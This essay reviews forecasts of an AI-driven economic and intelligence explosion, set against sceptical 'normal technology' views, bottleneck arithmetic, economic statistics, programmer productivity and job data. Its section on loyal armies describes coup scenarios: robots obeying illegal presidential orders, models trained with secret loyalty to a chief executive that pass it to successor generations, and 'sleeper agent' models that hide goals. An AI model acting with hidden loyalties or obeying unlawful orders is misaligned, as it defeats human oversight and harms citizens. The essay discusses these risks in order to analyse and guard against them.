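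Rules and schedules would also lag. Even in the emergency of 2020, when everyone involved wanted to move quickly, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI advisers could help officials understand a problem sooner, but the officials would still have to read the advice, decide whether to trust it and vote.

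### Loyal armies and bureaucracies

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fire their weapons, clerks to process arrest warrants and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check, including in established democracies.

In one of their scenarios, a country buys robots to replace its soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Years later a president gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out. Strikes and protests then have little effect, because machines can also do the strikers' jobs.

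Loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do a company's research to make the next generation of models loyal to him personally. Each generation would then pass that loyalty on to the next, until a government bought one of the models for its army. This route depends on automated AI research because, at present, too many engineers would notice. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but Davidson and his co-authors say such deception is still basic and easy to discover.

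A third possibility is that a few people get sole use of the most capable systems. They could then have millions of AI systems working as expert strategists and hackers, with none of them exposing the plan to the press. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, and success at alignment might even make a coup easier. A company might also gain power without plotting to seize it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased systems, describes how a government could come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic work until the company held power no one had voted to give it.

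*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a useful objection to such arguments, which is that anyone who predicts that concentrated power will become permanent has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors offer an explanation, since one of those means is refusal by soldiers and officials, and loyal machines would eliminate it. But their first two routes work only if armies and governments hand over much of their work to AI, so a country would be protected by slow adoption or by a rule that kept enough people in the chain of command. It is uncertain whether a government would keep such a rule while its rivals automated.

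### Wealth and the advantage of an early lead

People who own little can still bargain with their labour. But if AI and robots did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of machines and land. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that ownership is already far more unequal than income. Pueyo reached a similar conclusion by looking at competition between firms. MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the conclusion to countries, arguing that a small early lead could grow into a very large one.

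They use a toy example in which growth itself keeps speeding up. Output at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead of the follower on the same curve. The ratio between the two economies is:

leader ÷ follower = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

| t | Follower's output | Leader's output | Ratio | Ratio under ordinary exponential growth, e^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
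| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 | 2.7 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader stays 2.7 times as large as the follower. With accelerating growth, it is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though it has done nothing to hold the follower back.

The result depends heavily on the size of the lead. The unit of time in the example is undefined, so a lead of one unit could be a month or a decade. If the lead were a tenth of a unit, the leader would be only 23% larger at t = 1 and 51% larger at t = 2.

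The acceleration also has to continue. If each economy's growth stopped speeding up at the level the curve gives for t = 2, the ratio would settle at about 55. Rich countries have no recent precedent for this kind of acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth per person at the economic frontier has been roughly constant for 150 years. World growth did speed up over the past 10,000 years, and one explanation is that for most of that time more output led to more people, who had more ideas. That link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, since a company can turn money directly into more of them.

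Finally, the example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers copy, buy and steal technology, and trade with whoever has it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) examines trade and the spread of technology as well as growth. He concludes that the leading country in AI could produce more than 99% of world output, but, in Forethought's summary, "only if it was trying hard to do so". This makes the toy example less alarming as a forecast. It also means other countries can bargain in advance over whether the leader will share its technology.

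A leader could try to secure its position by claiming resources before others saw their value. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention rare minerals, sites for power stations, huge numbers of patents, and solar farms on the high seas. The largest resources would be in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Forethought expects these resources to let a dominant country keep its position rather than make an ordinary one dominant, unless the race for space is winner-takes-all.

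### How power could become permanent

Dictatorships can change when dictators die, their supporters change sides or their successors have other ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could weaken each of these causes and so produce lock-in.

A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and replace its workforce with new copies whenever it liked. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy the words exactly, but readers still interpret them differently. A stored model would preserve the interpreter as well. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help the regime find dissenters before they could organise. Advances in neuroscience might eventually let believers make their own convictions, or their children's, almost impossible to change.

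Lock-in could also begin with an agreement. Two countries might build their automated armies so that neither could break a treaty, and then be unable to cancel it if both came to regret it. A world government set up to manage the explosion might last a very long time, because it would have no competitors and AI systems could enforce its constitution.

Several of these technologies have good uses. The surveillance that protects a dictator could also catch someone building a biological weapon or planning a coup, and binding treaties could prevent wars. Banning them outright would mean losing these benefits, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on who controls the technologies. The claims about permanence are the most speculative in the paper. A stored model might stay loyal forever, but it would have to keep ruling a world its makers had not foreseen.

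### Losing influence without an explosion

People could also lose power slowly, without a coup or any sudden jump in AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to run, which gives people an influence they rarely notice because they have never been without it. As AI takes over more of the work, this second influence disappears and the first weakens.

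In the economy, wages would shrink as a share of income, so household spending would determine less of what firms produce. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but control a tiny share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. Culture could change in a similar way if AI systems produced most of the stories, news and companionship, because ideas could then spread even if they were of little use to the people who live with them.

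They compare states that live on AI revenue to countries that live on oil. Governments funded by oil have less need to tax their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used AI for its police and offices, would depend on its citizens even less. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive the change if they exist before the money arrives.

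The three systems also affect one another. At present a state can restrain companies, and public opinion can restrain a state. But rich AI companies could pay for political influence, obtain weaker rules and become richer, while AI-generated media made the result seem normal. If all three systems drifted in the same direction, people would have no way left to correct any of them.

The proposed remedies include measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human control of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and using AI to help citizens take part in politics. Most of these can hurt a firm or country that adopts them alone. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that requires human control may fall behind its rivals, so the remedies work best if many countries adopt them together.

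This argument matters to people who doubt there will be an explosion, because it assumes only continued progress and ordinary competition. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts take uninterrupted progress for granted. A gradual loss is also less urgent in one respect, since voters would have years to notice it. They might not notice, though, if each step made life a little more convenient.

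### Why later AI might come too late

Even if all these dangers are real, it might be sensible to work only on alignment now and leave the rest for later. Plans for taxation or space law would be useless if superintelligence turned out to be hostile, and an aligned one could solve such problems far better than anyone can today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems but give several kinds of exception. The simplest is a problem that arrives before the help does. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and the later superintelligence would then belong to that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of a takeover by AI itself, because AI systems could take power more easily with help from people who already had some.

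Early rules can also last. The main treaty on outer space has stood for nearly 60 years, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by about 2027. Technical standards and laws from the early internet still shape it. The norms countries are now forming on autonomous weapons could affect how large their robot armies become.

Other preparations take a long time. Treaties and new institutions need years of negotiation, and politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever was in charge when an explosion began would probably have been chosen well before it. Officials also need time to learn. In early 2025 British and American civil servants who did sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models, although the public could. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change procurement rules and train staff before they urgently need the models'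 advice.

Someone also has to decide how AI systems should behave in rare but important cases. A military system might have instructions to obey both the president and the constitution. Before an army relies on it, its developers need to decide how strong the evidence must be that an order is unconstitutional for the system to refuse it.

The argument about delays is especially hard for sceptics to dismiss because it depends on institutions being slow, which is also one of sceptics' main reasons for expecting ordinary social change. If an explosion does come, slow institutions that wait for proof will have too little time to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that it has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% for research that Claude leads is a different measure, but it shows that companies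 could report something similar.

### A bargain that needs an unknown winner

The United States and China could agree that whichever of them reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, but they would have to do so before it was clear which would get there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want this agreement, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it.

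This is true if each extra share is worth less than the one before. For example, let the value of an outcome be the square root of the share one gets:

- A certain 20% is worth √0.20, or about 0.45.
- A 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20 × √1, or 0.20.

For the country that is behind, the agreement is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. The favourite gains too, since a guaranteed 80% share is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80. Both countries would therefore sign before the race ended. Afterwards the winner would refuse, because it would already hold everything, which is worth 1, and sharing would reduce this to 0.89 if the favourite had won.

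The bargain can survive a little overconfidence, but it fails if the countries disagree too much about their chances of winning. With the same square-root values, a country that believes it has an 80% chance will accept no less than a 64% share, because √0.64 is 0.80. If both countries believe this, they need 128% between them, so no deal is possible. If each believes it has a 60% chance, each will settle for 36%, and a deal is easy even though they cannot both be right. Leaders who care mainly about defeating a rival or spreading an ideology may not have square-root values.

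The larger problem is enforcement, because a winner with overwhelming power could ignore its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very difficult, but they hope AI could help, for instance by running armies that are unable to break a treaty. That technology would have to exist, and both sides would have to trust it, before either was clearly ahead.

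The same reasoning may work better inside a country. Almost everyone in the United States would probably agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it was clear who stood to gain from such control, the people who stood to gain would resist new limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits while they don't know who would benefit without them. They cite George Washington, who chose not to seek a third term.

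They propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Independent experts would check models for secret loyalties, and companies would share their most capable systems with outside bodies instead of keeping them for a few executives. A determined leader could cancel some of these measures, but doing so would take time and warn other people. Adopting the measures does not require a predicted date for superintelligence, but they have to be in place before AI can give real help with a coup.

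### The risk of preparing for the wrong thing

Planning early is useful only if the plans fit what happens. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, doubt that plans for superintelligence would fit. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, infers that laws written now against the catastrophic harms of superintelligence would address the wrong problems. He notes that the objection applies only to the more aggressive safety laws, such as the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs and other present harms.

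MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with much of this. They say decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the next century's problems, and they name several things people should mostly leave until later. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. Nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences will probably come late in the explosion, when better help is available, so they want only a few people to develop expertise in them for now.

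They also answer the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Most of its problems, they write, were not about steam engines or spinning jennies. Someone who could not have imagined an electric motor could still have asked who would own the factories and what would happen to people whose skills lost their value. Similarly, a rule against one person commanding an army of machines does not depend on how the machines work.

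The objection is stronger against some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's other proposals. They want early work on rules for missions to other stars and on legal rights for digital minds, although nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. If early rules last for decades, their mistakes will too, which is a good reason to prefer research to legislation or to write rules that expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this, calling research the most important work on digital minds for now and suggesting that limits on claiming resources in space could be temporary.

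MacAskill and Moorhouse propose bringing the start of the explosion forward, so that software has less room to improve once AI takes over the research, which would make the fastest period easier to manage. If this reasoning is wrong, governments would lose time to prepare without any benefit. They compare preparation to home insurance, which is cheap but which nobody can buy once a fire has started. The comparison fits training officials or agreeing on a warning signal, but not speeding up the research.

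Ohm thinks a singularity is unlikely, but he still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience, a society's capacity to limit and recover from shocks. He would rather deal with the power of a few technology companies and their political allies, which he considers the most obvious reason advanced AI might do runaway harm. He disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about almost everything that lies ahead, but all three want limits on concentrated power now. Such limits are unlikely to be misdirected, because the companies already exist.

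## Why sceptics expect slow and ordinary social effects

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt plans for superintelligence because their general theory of how technology changes societies leaves little room for sudden breaks. They set out the theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their examples of "normal" technology include electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to change most people's work. But they expect the change to take decades, with people and organisations in control of it, and they present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty.

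Thorstad argued against the idea that AI would keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of his doubts, but their forecast does not depend on them. They expect slow social effects even if AI keeps improving quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they therefore correct readers who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 model had disappointed them. Neither a poor model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. The useful evidence is how quickly workplaces and institutions change, rather than how well AI models score on tests.

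### Four stages and their brakes

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies develop products from it. People and firms adopt the products, and finally the technology diffuses, which can require new kinds of organisation, new laws and new habits. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, applies these stages to programming and lists what slows each one.

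| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | AI code editors | Trials of how much the product helps professionals | Models can do more than they do reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
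| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A technology changes society only after it has gone through all four stages, so the slowest stage limits how quickly society changes. If AI systems took over AI research and invented methods ten times faster, they would shorten only the first stage.

Organisations are very slow to adopt new methods where a mistake can ruin someone's life. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as judging whether a defendant is dangerous. Most still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. There are good reasons for this caution. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One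 of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

The need for tacit knowledge, the things an organisation's staff know but have never written down, also slows AI's social effects. AI systems have to learn these things on the job rather than from the internet, separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm, and firms may not want to share their data. Such learning is slow when errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving and so produced more data, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely put large numbers of cars that drove badly on the road.

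Some knowledge, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, can come only from experiments on people. Societies limit how many of these experiments they allow, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should continue to do so. AI could help researchers choose a better drug to test, but a five-year survival rate would still take five years to measure.

Sceptics put the most emphasis on the time it takes to reorganise work, and their main example is the factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric power source, changed nothing else, and gained very little. The economic historian Paul David found that the benefits did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. They appeared once owners understood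 that electricity could deliver power anywhere in a building, which let them arrange the whole factory around a production line. This required new buildings, different training and hiring, and more autonomy for workers, and each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

Some organisations take even longer. According to the guide, air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

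Better AI would weaken some of these brakes more than others. Drug trials take years because the body takes years to show a drug's effects, and no AI model can change that. Tacit knowledge looks like a weaker brake, since an AI system that works alongside staff for a year could learn much of it and share it between offices overnight. The history of factories shows that a useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, but it is not enough to predict how long AI will take. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more research on how long the lags are and what causes them.

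### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that a process takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of it 100 times faster while the rest stays as it was. The fast part shrinks to 0.8 days and the slow part still takes 20, so the whole process takes 20.8 days. It is only about 4.8 times faster than before. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

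| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does only part of a process, making it faster soon stops helping. If AI does 80% of the work, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process only five times faster. Giving AI more of the work keeps helping, and the biggest gains come from the last few per cent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will always have to check what AI does, and that even if AI carries out 99% of the work, this last 1% will prevent a singularity. It would prevent infinite growth, but the process could still become up to 100 times faster, which would not be an ordinary change.

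The slow part can also change in size, though the formula treats it as fixed. Firms can shrink it by redesigning the work, as factory owners eventually did, or it can grow, because AI produces more code for people to check. Fisher and Severini describe a similar problem between sectors, where a lack of innovation in one can stifle growth in those that depend on it, which then become bottlenecks for others. In the economist Benjamin Jones's (2025) model of research, the speed-up in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how tight the bottlenecks are. AI could therefore transform software design while cancer treatment advanced much more slowly.

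### Why self-improvement does not worry Narayanan

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the published version of his July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan says people should take recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) seriously. He is not very worried about it, though, because he thinks people confuse it with three other things: humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Many of his colleagues assume that these would follow almost automatically from self-improvement, but he argues that none of the four implies any of the others.

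A company that announced self-improvement might mean only that its model suggests many small changes to its own design, a computer tests them, and the company keeps the ones that work. Engineers have automated searches like this for years. A much stronger claim would be that AI had replaced the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas go into improving it. Narayanan expects self-improvement to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and least with creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. He concedes that there may be a few counterexamples in narrow fields, such as the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, though a computer can also check proofs.

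Narayanan's argument about the economy does not depend on creativity. He thinks existing models could transform the economy without further improvement, but that it would take a couple of decades. Firms first have to connect the models to their other systems, supply professional knowledge the models lack, and wait for legislators to change laws that forbid some uses.

The models also have to become more reliable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that is right 70% of the time might do the same seven tasks in ten correctly every time, so a firm could hand over those seven. Or it might fail without warning on any task three times in ten, so the firm could safely hand over none. Narayanan says none of the agent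 benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

Narayanan thinks superintelligence would face limits that no laboratory can remove. Medical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too quickly. Narayanan suspects that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, and that people who use AI as a tool can keep ahead of AI acting alone. He and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. This is one of the few claims in the theory that a better AI model could refute directly.

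Narayanan allows one large exception to his framework, which he says is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He argues that a laboratory breakthrough would be unlikely to cause one, because the obstacles are outside the laboratory. In the guide, he and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wholly wrong rather than slightly wrong. A government cannot use a forecast that holds only until a discontinuity to estimate how likely the discontinuity is, which is what worries advocates of planning.

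### Looking for a singularity in the economic statistics

If AI were transforming the economy, national statistics would eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out which figures to watch. He built a model in which the outcome depends mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If they replace labour easily enough, they make up a growing share of the economy's inputs. Growth then keeps speeding up, because machines can produce more computers and software but not more workers.

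In one of his simulations, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. It accelerates in this way only if the elasticity is above 1. Wages soar too, although almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus derived six tests and applied them to US data that ended around 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of them every month and adds new ones.

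| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Left out, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out, could go either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
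| Official statistics miss more and more productivity growth | Negative | Left out, hard to measure |

Nordhaus counted growth of 20% a year as a singularity. In his simulation, the economy reaches that rate when capital's share of income is about 80%. If that share kept rising as it had since 2000, it would reach 80% in about 2100, and information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and repeated this in the 2021 journal version of the paper.

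The Stanford researchers reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, seeing "no decisive evidence" of a transformation overall. Of their 12 indicators, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. Output and labour productivity were growing much as before. Real interest rates were somewhat high, which fits a transformation because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save. Electricity generation was also growing slightly faster than usual.

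The two strong results are less dramatic than they seem. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each figure with its trend level in 2010, so a trend that started long before modern AI counts as evidence if it simply continues. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock were both already rising. The neutral results also offer little reassurance, because the lab chose direct measures of economic impact, which would show an explosion inside AI companies only after it had spread to everyone else. Nordhaus's dates are an even weaker guide, because he extended past trends that an intelligence explosion would break.

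Daron Acemoglu, another economist, made the sceptics' best-known estimate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports that he expected AI to raise total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He lowered this to less than 0.53% because some tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, so they are hard for AI to learn. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

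Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024, before most programmers used AI agents, and it is now mainly of historical interest. It already looked low by one measure at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The top of that range is more than Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade, although he was estimating total factor productivity, which is a different measure.

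Growth in newer models ranges from a mild acceleration to an explosion. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats every task as a possible "weak link", so even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. It estimates that American businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines used for tasks already automated. As in the bottleneck table, the number of tasks machines do matters more than how fast they do them.

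Jones and Tonetti project that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth will speed up but reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth will explode, but not until about 2060. They call these results preliminary. To find out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

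The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reached a singularity within six years with only 5% automation outside software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth only when machines take over the last weak links. Reviewing many such models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. So the economists disagree more about how much a partly automated economy can do while people still perform the rest than about what full automation would do. Programming offers some evidence on the effects of partial automation.

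### What happened to programmers' output

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves a record at each step, from lines of code to finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used these records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared their subsequent work. The table shows the combined effect of all the AI tools, including agents that work on their own.

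| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gains from AI shrink at every step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more code does little to replace the people who review and release it. They also found that new products had become more common since mid-2025 in four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but total use of new products in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new products may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which.

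These results fit Narayanan's picture. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software work before AI. The rest was deciding what to build and delivering something the programmer can answer for. If AI made that third 2.8 times faster, in line with the rise in commits, the bottleneck formula would give an overall speed-up of about 1.3. The exact match with releases is partly luck, since commits do not measure time. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Because the developers chose when to adopt AI, the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.

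In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer, and this figure had nearly doubled by the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and their output kept rising as they gained experience. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

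Both sides can use this study. Ten months is very short compared with the 40 years factories took. When the number of changes per reviewer doubled, the company relied more on automated review, which soon covered more changes than human reviewers did. Human reviewers also approved changes without comment more often. A bottleneck that might have lasted for years eased within months, without visible damage so far, as the share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat.

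A sceptic can reply that the gains were large in newer parts of the company's code but very small in the oldest, much as electric motors did little for factories built around steam. He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit what engineers could spend on it. They also warn that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity. Demirer and colleagues' figures show how much of such a gain can be lost before the software reaches users.

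### Low unemployment and missing jobs

American employment figures show no collapse. HRD America reports in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that unemployment was 4.0% in November, while hiring stalled and payrolls fell slightly. This rules out mass unemployment from AI in late 2026, but AI could still be reducing hiring without raising the unemployment rate, because people who stay in education or give up looking for work do not count as unemployed.

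The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, looked for such an effect with RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that they found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

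That finding is a problem for part of Narayanan's case. He argues that companies that blamed layoffs on AI were under financial pressure in every case he examined, but this does not explain jobs that employers never created. He also points to occupations that survived predictions of their end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected radiologists to be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown, and translators' employment has stayed roughly stable. These examples show that jobs can survive AI that is good at their main task, but the number of jobs can stay stable while employers hire fewer beginners.

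The count of missing jobs is weak evidence about AI in particular. It depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020. The fall also began only five months after ChatGPT's release. AI could hardly have been doing much office work by then, since it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours more than a year later. Something else probably started the decline, even if AI has since added to it. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

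### Whether the comparison with electricity holds

AI could spread much faster than electricity did, because it arrives through computers and networks that people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. They reply that access is cheap and use is light, so AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use. That was a fair reply to figures from 2024, but light use can quickly become heavy. At the software company, AI wrote almost none of the pull requests before mid-2025 and about 90% by April 2026.

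Nordhaus thought the singularity was distant, but he also thought it would differ in kind from earlier technologies. Electricity multiplied what workers could do, whereas the machines in a singularity would replace the intelligence that makes workers necessary. In his example, an airline that needs one pilot per plane instead of two doubles each pilot's productivity, but if it needs no pilots, labour productivity becomes infinite. Past technologies rarely eliminated the need for workers across a whole economy, so we can learn little from them about how quickly things would change if AI did.

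Slow diffusion protects society only from effects that require many people to change what they do. An army can use AI to plan attacks before any hospital or bank has reorganised itself, and a company can use its best models in its own laboratory without selling them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and unusual dynamics. They worry about concentrated power, and regard a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device as a bigger problem than accidents with AI. But their timetable of decades is based on factories, offices and hospitals, and it does not apply to a coup by a few people using AI systems loyal to them.

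In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) expects bottlenecks to delay the large economic gains from AI, but he thinks the same weak links may make some of the dangers arrive sooner. If every part of a system is essential, progress is slow because people have to improve nearly all the parts, but an attacker needs to break only one. Someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while most offices were still learning to use AI.

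## Whether planning for a speculative future is legitimate or distracts from present harms

Some critics object to planning for a singularity regardless of how fast it is forecast to happen. They argue that governments should not base policy on events this speculative, or that planning diverts effort from helping people whom AI already harms. Philosophers debated the objection about speculation at length in the 2000s, before the present AI boom, in relation to nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules).

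### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to bring machines that read thoughts and treatments that stop ageing, and ethicists began to debate whether people would have a right to them. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused both sides of that debate of treating a remote possibility as a certainty. They begin a sentence with "if" some technology became possible and end it with a consequence that demands attention now, as though the technology were sure to arrive.

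In one of his examples, Nordmann accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But people can easily shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts research on immortality is complicit in murder. A very unlikely possibility then becomes the grounds for a duty to pay for the research.

Extrapolating a trend can also hide the "if". A workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits four years later. It said that at "a similar rate of progress" they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. The forecast depends heavily on what "similar" means. If patients had gained the same number of bits every year, they would have reached about 173 bits a minute by 2020, or roughly 22 letters. If their speed had kept growing 20-fold every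 four years, they would have passed a million bits a minute, far faster than anyone can talk. Nordmann's deeper objection was that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts.

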